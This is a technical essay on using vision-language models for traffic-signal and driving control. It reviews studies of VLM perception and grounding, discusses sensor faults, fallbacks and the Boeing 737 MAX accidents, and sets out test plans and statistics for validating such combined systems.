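In *VLALight*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue for controlling traffic signals directly from video. Simulators supply exact counts, queue lengths and occupancy, but on real roads, limited coverage, failed sensors and interrupted communication can make these numbers incomplete or unreliable. Many intersections already have cameras, and video shows road geometry and vehicle movements that a list of predefined quantities leaves out. The argument is strongest for a city with working cameras and no working loop detectors, where the alternative to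 video is a fixed timetable.

### VLALight: from roadside video to a green light

VLALight is a vision-language-action model that chooses a signal phase every 30 seconds.

1. Four cameras, one for each approach, supply six frames each.
2. The model writes down, for each phase, how many vehicles it would serve, how many of them have stopped and how both numbers have changed.
3. A program adds the model's counts for neighbouring intersections and an estimate of the vehicles about to arrive.
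4. The model reads all of this as text and picks a phase, either directly or after writing a short comparison.
5. The chosen phase gets 25 seconds of green, followed by five seconds of yellow.

The second step produces something close to a sensor state, except that every number comes from the model and has no uncertainty or validity flag. An engineer could compare these numbers with loop counts, but the paper doesn't report their error rates, which somebody deciding whether to install the system would most need to know. The period the changes cover is also unclear, because the published prompt spaces the frames five seconds apart and the worked examples space them one second apart.

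The prompt handles one kind of missing data well by instructing the model not to treat a missing frame from a neighbouring intersection as zero vehicles.

### Measurements in training but not in operation

VLALight started as Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that could not produce a valid signal choice before training. The researchers first trained it to use the video to reproduce the simulator's true vehicle counts, queue lengths and changes. They then trained it to imitate example decisions written by a larger model that had access to the true traffic state.

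In the last stage, the model controlled simulated traffic by trial and error. Its reward rose when the true queue at its own intersection shrank over one 30-second interval, and when the total queue across the network shrank over three such intervals.

Measurements ground VLALight's behaviour during training, but no measurement can correct it in operation. If the model writes "four stopped" when seven cars are waiting, its second stage receives the incorrect count of four.

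The table gives average travel times in seconds. Jinan has 12 intersections, Hangzhou 16 and New York 196. LLMLight and CoLLMLight are controllers built on language models, and MaxPressure is the fixed rule that also appeared in the VLMLight comparison.

| Controller | Input | Jinan 1 | Hangzhou 1 | New York 1 | New York 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | none | 459 | 544 | 1,464 | 1,667 |
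| MaxPressure | complete simulator state | 271 | 306 | 1,215 | 1,467 |
| LLMLight | complete simulator state | 264 | 300 | 1,052 | 1,347 |
| CoLLMLight | complete simulator state | 265 | 295 | 1,009 | 1,264 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no traffic training | images | 720 | 527 | 1,621 | 1,783 |
| VLALight | video | 267 | 295 | 976 | 1,240 |

Across seven traffic datasets and three measures (travel time, queue length and waiting time), VLALight had the best result in 16 of 21 comparisons. In the other five, it was within 2% of the best. Its lead was largest on the New York traffic, which it had never trained on. VLALight had no access to the true counts, so these results show that a trained model can extract enough from clean video to control signals well.

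The untrained Qwen model was clearly slower than fixed timing on five of the seven datasets. An engineer who connects a general-purpose VLM to the cameras and asks it to choose a signal phase should expect results closer to these.

VLALight's lead probably comes from learning to coordinate intersections. It can't come from better information about the traffic, because its rivals had the exact numbers. After the supervised stages alone, VLALight averaged 1,171 seconds on New York 1, well behind CoLLMLight, and a final stage of trial-and-error training reduced that to 976. When the researchers removed parts of that final stage one at a time, removing the information from neighbouring intersections hurt performance most. The most informative comparison, which is missing, would run VLALight's own decision stage with the true counts in place of the model's. The difference between the two versions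 would show how much the perception errors worsen its results.

The experiment also leaves out the failures that motivate the design. The competing methods received complete and accurate states throughout, and VLALight received undamaged video. The results therefore don't show whether VLALight with a fogged camera lens would do better or worse than the competing methods with a failed loop detector.

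Reading video also takes time. On two H100 graphics processors, decisions took 3.9 seconds on average, including 2.6 seconds for perception. Decisions with a written comparison averaged 4.5 seconds, half a second less than the yellow interval.

### Commit2Drive: labels from logged motion

Driving models have a related problem with their training data. The text that accompanies a recorded scene often contradicts what the driver did next. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, found that the speed descriptions used to train an earlier model, MindDrive, matched the expert driver's next three seconds in only 40% of frames. They replaced the descriptions with labels that a program computes from the logged motion:

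$$\Phi = \begin{cases} \text{STOP} & v_3 < 0.5 \\ \text{SLOW} & v_3 - v_0 < -1 \\ \text{ACCEL} & v_3 - v_0 > 1 \\ \text{KEEP} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_0$ is the current speed and $v_3$ is the speed three seconds later, both in metres per second. The program tests the cases from top to bottom. A car that goes from 8 to 5 m/s gets the label SLOW, regardless of how the scene was described.

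For each of the other decisions, the program keeps the expert's path but changes the speed along it, then checks whether the car would have hit anything recorded in the log. It also rules out keeping speed or accelerating when a red light's stop line is within reach. The model trains on several allowed decisions for one scene, each with its own motion, so it has to use the decision when it plans.

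With this method, the model's stated decision differed from its planned motion in 1.8% of frames on ten simulated routes, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. But the stated decision differed from the motion the car then made in 52.4% of frames, compared with 80.2% for MindDrive. The model makes a new plan at every step, so a later plan can replace "slow down" before the car has slowed. An accident investigator who found "slow down" in the log would still need the speed record to establish what the car did.

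In training, a program writes sentences such as "car 12 m ahead, in lane, stationary" from the simulator's exact positions, but in operation it writes them from the output of the model's own detectors, which use only cameras. If those detectors miss a pedestrian, the prompt contains "none within 30 m", the same words it would contain if no pedestrian were there.

Commit2Drive's planner accepts a STOP from an outside rule without retraining, so an engineer could connect a range sensor through such a rule. The researchers tried two rules that used the model's perception instead, and the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6 with them active.

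Both systems learned from labels that a simulator generates automatically. At a real intersection, somebody has to collect the true counts with temporary sensors or by hand, then test whether systems trained on rendered cars still work in headlight glare and spray, or when a lorry hides half the queue. A simulator contains only the faults that its programmers put in, so it cannot show how often unexpected ones occur.

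### An undercount that grows with traffic

Different sensor faults need different checks. Bias is hard to notice because the readings still arrive on time and look reasonable.

*Data collection from highways* (Lopes, Lira and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap camera-based vehicle counter built and tested between 2016 and 2018. The counter removes the static background from each frame and checks whether anything is on an imaginary line across each lane. It adds one to the count when the line changes from occupied to empty. When one vehicle closely follows another, the two can merge into one moving shape, so the line stays occupied and the counter records only one vehicle.

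The counter was exactly right on two clips of about half a minute each. It counted 2,014 of 2,352 vehicles on a 35-minute recording and 81 of 102 (79.4%, although the paper prints 83.3%) on a four-minute one. The researchers attribute the undercounts mainly to merging in dense or slow traffic, and warn that evaluations on short, selected clips are nearly worthless.

Multiplying every count by 1.17 would correct this counter's total for the 35 minutes, but it would overcount vehicles in light traffic and still undercount them in heavy traffic, when green time matters most. The correction has to vary with traffic density, which the counter also underestimates.

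Comparing entries with exits can sometimes reveal such a bias. Suppose 480 vehicles an hour pass through the north lane, and the entry counter misses 14% of them and the exit counter 4%. The running total of entries minus exits then falls by 48 vehicles an hour, or one every 75 seconds, and soon becomes negative. A program that replaces negative totals with zero without reporting them would hide the best evidence of the fault.

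The same counter can miss vehicles when its computer overheats. The processor slows down and drops frames, so vehicles can cross the line between frames without being counted. In the researchers' example, the line is six pixels thick and one metre of road covers ten pixels. At 60 km/h, a vehicle moves 5.6 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, so its centre always lands on the line in at least one frame. At 15 frames a second it moves 11.1 pixels per frame, and the counter misses nearly half the vehicles. The frame rate therefore belongs in the validity check, even though no decision uses it.

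### Missing and false signal states

Dropout, the loss of readings, is easy to handle when the program knows that a reading is missing. The gaps can be large. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second driving scenes recorded by self-driving cars, 71.7% of traffic-light states were missing or unknown, according to *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The main reason is that a car's cameras capture the lights facing its own approach but seldom those for cross traffic.

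Some of the recorded signal states were also wrong. In 15.7% of the scenes with signals, at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light, a rate far too high to be real. In one scene, several vehicles crossed the stop line at speed while the record showed red.

Yan and colleagues used the vehicles' movements to correct the recorded traffic-light states. A car that approaches the stop line fast without braking suggests a green light, while one that brakes hard or stands still suggests red. Each nearby vehicle contributes at most one point of confidence. The program fills in any missing state with its estimate, but it overrides a recorded state only if the confidence is at least 1.0, the equivalent of one fully informative vehicle. It then chooses the closest combination of lights that the intersection allows, so that conflicting directions never have green at the same time.

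Apparent red-light running fell to 2.9% of scenes. That figure is partly circular, because the method assigns light states from vehicle movements and the test also uses vehicle movements to check them. If a driver really ran a red light, the method could record the light as green. A simulation with known light states is better evidence. In it, the researchers hid 80% of the states on the other approaches and falsified 5% of the visible ones, and the method got 96–98% of all states right.

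The correction works offline and uses one second of movement after each moment. A car on the road could use a version without that later movement, but only to make its decisions more cautious. Cross traffic moving through the intersection is a good reason to distrust a reading of "green", but other cars moving forward should never turn a reading of "red" into permission to go.

### Late readings, swapped lanes and false messages

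A maximum age protects against delay only if the time stamp records when the detector took the measurement. Suppose a network fault holds back loop messages for 20 seconds, and a gateway stamps each one when it arrives. Every count then looks current even though it is 20 seconds old. If the queue has been discharging one car every two seconds, the count is ten cars too high. To prevent this error, the detector itself has to time-stamp each measurement.

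A wrong lane assignment attributes accurate counts to the wrong lanes. A technician might, for example, connect the north and east loops to each other's inputs after roadworks. No range check will find the error, and in even traffic the two counts may be too similar to raise suspicion. Comparing the counts with the signal can reveal it. After ten seconds of green for the north, the north count should fall by about five cars, apart from new arrivals. If the east count falls instead, the wires are probably swapped. An image-based controller is no safer from this kind of error, because its program also needs to know which camera faces east.

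Spoofing is deliberate false input, such as a transmitter that imitates an ambulance to get a green light. A digital signature lets the program reject messages from unknown devices. An attacker can still record a genuine message and send it again, so the signed content must include the time and the program must reject old messages. The program can also check the claimed movement. An ambulance reported 45 metres from the stop line at 15 m/s should cross the stop-line loop about three seconds later if the lane is clear. If no vehicle does, the system can refuse the transmitter's next request, although the signal may already have changed for the first one.

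### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when an automatic function acts on one faulty sensor. The aircraft has two vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when that angle appeared too high, and it used only one vane at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that the left vane read about 21 degrees too high, after a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots kept countering it until they lost control. On the previous flight, another crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed. The warning for disagreement between the vanes, which should have alerted the pilots, was not working.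 The KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and crew training.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The reading from its left angle-of-attack vane had jumped to about 75 degrees while the reading from the right one stayed near 15. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane.

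For designing a sensor check, the size of the two errors matters more than that dispute. A simple range check could have rejected 75 degrees, which is implausible for an airliner just after take-off. A constant offset of 21 degrees can produce believable values, so finding it requires a comparison with something else. Comparing the readings with those from the right vane would have exposed both faults.

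The US Federal Aviation Administration approved revised software in 2020 that compares the two vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The software also lets MCAS activate only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so the design needed a safe response that uses neither.

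### Rules for readings that may be wrong

The program should first check that each reading is valid by rejecting impossible values and testing how fast the reading changes and whether it is stuck. If a stop-line loop stays occupied through three green lights, either a car has broken down on it or the loop is faulty, and both need attention. The program should also check that entry and exit totals balance over time and that supporting signals, such as the frame rate, stay within limits.

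The second rule is to add a sensor that fails for different reasons, because even a small shared cause makes simultaneous faults much more likely. If two loops are each faulty 1% of the time and a tenth of those faults come from their common power supply, both are faulty at once about eleven times as often as they would be if their faults were independent. A radar on a separate supply therefore helps more than another loop in the same cabinet.

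A dead detector sends nothing, not even a fault message, so the program should switch to the fallback by itself when a reading passes its maximum age.

Every field needs its own fallback. For the intersection, they could look like this:

| Missing field | Assumption | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in north lane | usual traffic for the time of day | fixed green of 20 s |
| Vehicle at north stop line | somebody is waiting | north gets green in every cycle |
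| Position of approaching car | a car may be close, at the speed limit | yellow long enough for that speed |
| Ambulance on a call | unknown | normal sequence, alert to an operator |
| Officer directing traffic | unknown | normal sequence, manual switch in the cabinet |

The second row assumes a waiting car because a needless green wastes about ten seconds, while a false "nobody waiting" can leave a driver at red indefinitely. Five fields that can each be present or missing give 32 combinations, so the designer has to test that the fallbacks work together or have the system switch to a fixed timetable when more than one or two fields are missing.

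A system like VLALight is also best used when the loops fail, because a trained model's count is likely to be more accurate than the usual traffic figure for that hour, especially after a football match. The program could let the count lengthen or shorten the 20-second green by six seconds, so a bad count would waste only a few seconds. The city could get this benefit and keep its loops.

### When the VLM disagrees with a working sensor

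A VLM's objections can be useful even when most of them are wrong. While building Commit2Drive's training data, Zhang and colleagues asked a VLM to review decisions that their program had classed as permissible or not. The VLM judged poorly, accepting only 52% of the permissible ones. But it also objected to keeping speed towards a nearby red light, which the first version of the program allowed. The researchers traced the objection to a missing rule and added it. This rule and a stop-sign rule they found in the same way changed the permitted decisions in 3.4% of the training frames. They did not let the VLM change any label on its own.

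A live system can treat disagreement between the loops and the VLM in the same way. Suppose the north loops are wrong in 1% of decisions and the VLM's count is wrong in 20%, independently of each other. The table shows the outcomes of 10,000 decisions when seven cars are waiting. The green times follow the earlier rule of two seconds per car, with a ten-second minimum.

| Sensor | VLM | Example | Decisions | Action |
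|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | loops 7, VLM 7 | 7,920 | Use the loops: 14 s of green. |
| Right | Wrong | loops 7, VLM 4 | 1,980 | Use the loops: 14 s. Check them, and log a VLM error if they pass. |
| Wrong | Right | loops 2, VLM 7 | 80 | Use the loops for now: 10 s. Check them, and if they fail, mark the count invalid and switch to the fixed 20 s. |
| Wrong | Wrong | loops 2, VLM 2 | 20 | Nothing reveals the error: 10 s. Only routine checks can find it. |

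The controller cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because in both it has only two numbers that differ. The sensor is wrong in 80 of those 2,060 disagreements, or 3.9%. If the VLM overrode the loops each time, it would replace a correct count in 96% of cases. Still, a fault is about four times as likely after a disagreement as before it, which justifies a check that takes almost no resources.

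Suppose the check compares the loops with a radar, and that it catches 90% of faulty readings and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. It then flags 72 of the 80 faulty readings and about 20 of the 1,980 good ones. When the check fails, the loops are wrong 78% of the time, which is enough to stop using them and send a technician.

The check should start only when the numerical disagreement test rejects the VLM's claim, and it must use evidence that doesn't come from the VLM's camera.

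The one-way rule still applies while the check runs. A car can usually slow down gently until the check is finished. Neither lengthening nor shortening a green light is clearly the cautious choice, so the loops continue to control it.

In the last row, the two numbers agree, so no check starts. The wrong examples in the table may not match exactly, and if they differ by enough, the check starts as usual. When they do match, the system needs scheduled tests, such as comparing the count with a person's count once a month during the busiest hour.

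## Testing whether decisions follow the measurements

Comparing the loops with a person's count shows whether the loops are accurate, but not whether the controller uses their numbers. Short queues on a quiet morning are weak evidence that the controller follows its sensors, because a signal that gave each direction 20 seconds in turn would also keep them short.

de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, found an extreme case of this problem on a simulated highway. "Zero-shot" means that the VLMs had no training for the task. The researchers first ran several policies that used no VLM, for 32 episodes each.

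| Policy | Average distance | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 514 m | 3.1% |
| Scripted controller with the true positions | 445 m | 37.5% |
| Random actions | 339 m | 78.1% |
| Always straight | 146 m | 100% |

The policy that always slowed crashed once, while the scripted controller crashed twelve times despite having exact information about the other vehicles. The script drove poorly because it defaulted to continuing straight at high speed. Still, the policy that always slowed did best without any input, so a VLM that answered "slow" to every picture would appear to drive safely.

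### Eight versions of one picture

De Curtò and colleagues tested whether a VLM's action depends on the image by changing only it and keeping the prompt the same. The model could answer LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, SLOW or STOP.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the true frame | reference for the other seven |
| Repeat | the same frame again | how often the answer changes by chance |
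| Blank | uniform grey | whether the image matters at all |
| Noise | random coloured pixels | whether any image content matters |
| Shuffled | another frame from the same scenario | whether this particular frame matters |
| Cross-scenario | a frame from another scenario | whether the type of scene matters |
| Text only | no image | whether the prompt alone produces the answer |
| Mirrored | the frame flipped across the lanes | whether left and right swap |

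The repeat condition measures the noise floor, $s$, which is the share of frames for which two identical calls give different actions. If $A$ is the share of frames for which the original and the blank image give the same action, the measured dependence on the image is

$$D = 1 - A, \qquad D_{\text{adj}} = D - s$$

The results for Kimi-K3 show why the correction matters. The model changed its answer for 77.1% of the frames when it received a blank image, and for 79.2% when it received the same image twice. $D_{\text{adj}}$ was therefore −2.1 percentage points, even though a standard significance test had found a clear effect for the blank image. De Curtò and colleagues note that this result applies to the settings they used, which made the model answer very briefly.

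MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the opposite result. It never changed its answer for a repeated image and always changed it for a blank grey one, so its $D_{\text{adj}}$ was 100%. Yet it answered SLOW for 142 of 144 real frames, whether the vehicle ahead was near or far. The model could tell a road from a blank image, but its actions showed almost no use of what was on the road.

Some apparent effects come from answers that a program cannot read. One model gave an unusable answer for 54 of 144 blank frames but only one of 144 real frames. This made its outputs seem to depend strongly on the image, but the dependence disappeared when the researchers compared only usable decisions.

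Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better. The median gap to the vehicle ahead was 5.0 metres when it answered STOP, 26.8 metres when it answered SLOW and 33.2 metres when it answered LEFT. With a blank image, noise or no image, it answered STOP all 432 times. This is good evidence that its actions depended on distance.

The reflection test revealed a fault that had not appeared in the other conditions. The simulator draws the road from above, running across the picture, so flipping the picture top to bottom swaps the lanes and should change an answer of LEFT to RIGHT. Qwen had answered LEFT for 50 original frames. For the reflected versions, it answered SLOW 25 times, LEFT 24 times and STOP once. It never answered RIGHT in any condition, and "LEFT" seems to have meant that the road was clear. Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner, the other model whose actions depended on distance, also failed to swap any of its 13 directional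 answers.

### Was the information in the picture?

A model might also fail because the picture lacks the necessary information or because the software delivers it badly. De Curtò and colleagues ruled out both explanations with a positive control, a conventional program that had only the image and computed the gap from its pixels. They compared this program with six VLMs that they ran on their own computer, giving the VLMs an enlarged view with a legend, a ten-metre ruler and the distance thresholds.

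Balanced accuracy in the next table is the average of accuracy on hazardous frames and accuracy on safe frames, so a model that always answers "hazard" scores 50%.

| Source of the estimate | Average gap error | Balanced accuracy | Correct left-right swaps | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only program | 0.090 m | 100% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 6.2 m | 53.4% | 15 of 112 | 1 of 12 |
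| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.0 m | 64.1% | 4 of 199 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.1 m | 86.7% | 9 of 93 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.3 m | 44.5% | 16 of 134 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.0 m | 85.8% | 0 of 43 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.7 m | 50.2% | 0 of 1 | 12 of 12 |

The last column is a poor measure of perception. The program that measured the gap to within nine centimetres crashed twice, while four VLMs with errors of 6 to 15 metres crashed once each. One of these, Qwen3.5, chose SLOW for 308 of its 310 decisions. Ministral had the smallest gap error of the six VLMs because it overestimated danger. It recognized 99.5% of the hazardous frames but only 7.4% of the safe ones.

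The researchers calibrated the image-only program to this simulator's graphics. Its tiny error shows that the distances could be worked out from the pictures, but not how well such a program would measure distances on a real road.

### A vote between two models

Two of the six VLMs, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, recognized nearby hazards fairly well despite their poor distance estimates. De Curtò and colleagues combined them in a vote. Each model judged the original picture and its mirror image, which gave four votes, and two votes for "hazard" were enough to declare one. They chose the models and the threshold using 16 frames and tested the vote on the other 272.

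The vote had a balanced accuracy of 0.954, compared with about 0.87 for Gemma 4 alone on the original pictures. The published rates imply that the vote missed 9 of 212 hazardous frames and raised false alarms on 3 of 60 safe ones.

When the system could abstain on a tie and leave the decision to a conventional controller, balanced accuracy rose to 0.973 on the 82.4% of frames it still judged. A tie had previously counted as a hazard, so abstaining removed the three false alarms but none of the nine missed hazards. Requiring all four votes to agree reduced the misses to one, but the system then judged only 64.7% of the frames.

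The vote can therefore support using a VLM as an additional warning, but not letting it steer, because neither model reliably swapped left and right.

### No collisions, and hardly any progress

In another experiment, a small simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among obstacles. Gemma 4 received the forward camera's image and once a second chose one of five intents, such as going left or stopping. A model predictive controller turned the intent into steering and speed five times a second.

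The vehicle reached the goal in 23 of 25 runs without the VLM but in 8 with it, because the VLM chose STOP on 81.6% of the steps. Mirroring the camera image did not change the number of runs that reached the goal, and a policy that always chose LEFT reached the goal in 24.

The vehicle never collided in the 25 runs with the VLM, but this was because of the controller. The simulator gave the controller the exact centre of every obstacle, and the controller kept clear of those positions whatever intent the VLM chose. Runs with random intents also had no collisions. In a second experiment, with 32 runs per version, the researchers withheld the obstacle positions from some versions of the system.

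| Experiment | Source of the intent | Controller had obstacle positions | Goals reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | yes | 23 of 25 | 0 |
| First | random | yes | 14 of 25 | 0 |
| First | VLM | yes | 8 of 25 | 0 |
| First | VLM with a blank image | yes | 0 of 25 | 0 |
| Second | none | yes | 30 of 32 | 2 |
| Second | none | no | 1 of 32 | 31 |
| Second | VLM, steering only | no | 0 of 32 | 32 |
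| Second | VLM, steering and speed | no | 0 of 32 | 11 |

In the last row, the VLM prevented some collisions by stopping on 87% of the steps, but the vehicle never reached its goal. This is evidence that measured positions can protect a vehicle from bad high-level choices, although the test used exact positions, which no real sensor would supply.

The study took place entirely in simulators. Most of its models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and it included none of the flagship models released in September 2026. The researchers devised the two-model vote after all six VLMs had failed the main test. To reduce the risk of fitting the vote to its own test data, they repeated the selection twelve times, leaving out one episode each time. Each repetition selected the same models and threshold, with a balanced accuracy of 0.951. The researchers call the planning experiment exploratory,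 partly because they could not recover the exact model identifier.

The results also depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave its most common action 37% of the time with the basic prompt and 96% after the researchers added worked examples. Telling it that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action raised the share to 93%. An engineer therefore has to test the exact prompt that the deployed system will use.

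### Driving questions without a picture

The same problem can go unnoticed when models are tested on real photographs. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve VLMs questions about road scenes, using clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog or a blocked lens), and completely black images.

Four of the models had almost the same accuracy on clean images when they chose among three answers about how an object was moving, but their accuracy differed when the images were black.

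| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |

Random guessing would give about 33%. But the questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can use these clues to guess which way a car is probably going. A model can also guess the most common answer. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built their test, the car went straight in 78.6% of the questions about its next movement, so they resampled the questions to balance the answers.

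A score that barely drops when the image gets worse may therefore be a bad sign. On questions about the car's own next movement, damaged images lowered people's average score from 69.5 to 54.1, but GPT-4o's only from 45.4 to 44.3. When the question mentioned the damage, many models became less accurate because they more often answered that they could not tell. That answer is more useful than a lucky guess if the controller has a fallback.

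These models are now old, but a newer study, *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026), found related problems. It asked six open-weight models the same yes-or-no questions about clear road scenes before and after adding fog, rain or snow. The share of answers that changed ranged from 13.4% for Moondream 2B to 39.3% for PaliGemma 3B.

Gangisetty and colleagues treat a higher share of changed answers as better, but that share includes wrong changes as well as right ones. Fog should change the answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" but leave many other answers unchanged. A test for a real system needs to specify the required answer for both versions of the picture.

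### A test plan for a combined system

An action that doesn't depend on the image is a failure when a VLM makes the decision alone, but it is required when the loops are supposed to set the green time. The tester therefore needs to write down the required action for every test before running it.

Each test starts from a recorded case with its image, sensor state and description. In the example here, the loops count seven cars in the north lane, which at two seconds per car gives 14 seconds of green.

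1. **Repeat the case unchanged.** Any difference between the two runs is the system's noise floor. It should be zero for a fixed rule.
2. **Hold the sensor state fixed and swap the image.** The replacements include a blank image, a longer queue, a mirrored view and a frame with one object removed. The green should stay at 14 seconds.
3. **Hold the image fixed and alter the sensor state.** If the loop count rises from 7 to 12, the green should rise to 24 seconds. This catches a controller that ignores both inputs, which would pass the image swap.
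4. **Inject wrong descriptions.** A program changes the VLM's count or adds an ambulance.
5. **Inject sensor faults.** The tester delays the loop's messages, stops them or adds an offset to the count.
6. **Record the result.** The log contains both inputs, the description, the chosen mode, the final action, the source that the action followed and whether the fallback fired.

The loop detector and the VLM must give counts that call for different actions, or the tester cannot tell from the log which count the controller used. For example, a loop count of 2 and a VLM count of 4 both produce the ten-second minimum green. Counts of 7 and 12 work better, and the tester should also swap them between the two sources, as in the published tests with conflicting images and captions.

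Testers should introduce a fault where it would arise in practice. If a tester changes a reading's age in the sensor table, the test covers only the age check. Delaying the message on its way from the detector also tests the time stamp, which might record the arrival time by mistake.

A tester can imitate a VLM inventing an object by adding "ambulance" to its description of a scene that has none. The tester can do this thousands of times without waiting for the VLM to make the mistake. Editing an ambulance into the picture doesn't imitate a false report, because a VLM that reports the ambulance has described the picture correctly.

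Removing an object tests whether the action depends on it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a driving model named in its reasoning and preserves the rest of the scene as closely as possible. The researchers select this object separately for each model, because models may name different objects in the same scene. They use human judgments to choose the most reliable removal method. Removing an irrelevant object of similar size is a sensible control, because a change of action would suggest that the editing itself had an effect.

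The model's explanation cannot replace these tests. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced driving models' written reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour. In the one scene they tested this way, Alpamayo-1.5's planned path never changed, and OpenREAD's path stayed the same whenever it had the images. One scene doesn't show how common this is, but across 13 models they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and the error of the planned path.

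The required results differ for other designs. For a mode selector, the tester has to check the mode as well as the action, because the wrong mode can produce the right phase by chance. Under the one-way rule, "child near the kerb" must lower the car's speed limit, while "safe to drive at 20 m/s" must leave it unchanged. If the VLM makes the decision from an image and a sensor table in its prompt, the tester can only measure how often it follows each source.

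### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented. In the system under test, the loops set the green time, and the VLM can request emergency mode only if a transponder confirms the ambulance. If the loop count is missing or too old, the green time defaults to 20 seconds.

| Test | Required result | Trials | Followed the loops | Followed the VLM | Fallback fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
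| Same inputs again | loops, 14 s | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Image swapped | loops, 14 s | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop count changed to 12 | loops, 24 s | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| VLM's count changed to 12 | loops, 14 s | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance added to the description, no transponder signal | loops, 14 s | 600 | 588 | 12 | 0 |
| Loop count 20 seconds old | fallback, 20 s | 600 | 29 | 0 | 571 |
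| Loop count missing | fallback, 20 s | 600 | 0 | 4 | 596 |

The system gave the required result in 4,155 of 4,200 trials, or 98.9%. But the controller treated an old count as current in nearly 5% of the trials with delayed messages, a serious fault that is easy to miss in the overall average. The engineer would look for how messages could be getting a new time stamp.

The twelve false ambulances point to a different fault. Emergency mode should have been impossible without a transponder signal, so some part of the program must bypass that condition. In the last row, the controller used the VLM's count four times when the loop count was missing. The specification required the fallback in those cases, although a designer might deliberately allow the VLM's count instead.

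After these replays, the system should control traffic in a simulator, where each action affects the next picture and loop count. The test should compare the full system with a fixed timetable, the same controller without the VLM, and the full system given a blank camera image.

### How many trials are enough

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

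$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. The 600 image swaps without a failure in the example support a bound of only 1 in 200.

With one failure, the same bound requires about 4,700 trials, and with two it requires about 6,300. If the engineers change the program to correct a failure, they need to run a new set of trials on the changed program.

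Trials of different faults shouldn't be pooled. Three thousand clean trials spread evenly over ten faults support a bound of 1 in 1,000 only for that mixture of faults. For each fault alone, the 300 trials support a bound of 1 in 100.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the condition occurs. A signal that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so at that rate it would make almost nine wrong decisions a day in ordinary operation. If a loop drops out once a month, the same rate would mean one wrong response to a dropout about every 83 years.

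### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds. They may all show the same queue, with the same lorry hiding part of it, in which case they amount to little more than one observation.

A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames in each clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same clip. With 30 clips of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames amount to about 59 independent trials. If none of them fails, the upper bound is roughly 5% instead of 0.1%.

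De Curtò and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole episodes instead of single frames. This gave a 95% interval of 0.895 to 0.990 for the two-model vote's balanced accuracy. Treating the 272 frames as independent would have given about 0.92 to 0.98, which is too narrow because the frames came from only twelve episodes.

The tester should therefore take one frame from each separate queue, or a few frames counted as one trial. The recordings should also cover different days, weather and traffic. Running a fixed program 3,000 times on identical inputs also gives only one observation, so a tester who injects faults must vary the counts, the length of the delay and the moment the fault begins.

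### What the standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents relevant to such tests for road vehicles. They don't apply to traffic signals or robot arms, but designers of those systems could borrow the approach.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, because the specification is incomplete or the technology is limited. ISO's examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. ISO considers these factors particularly relevant to machine learning.

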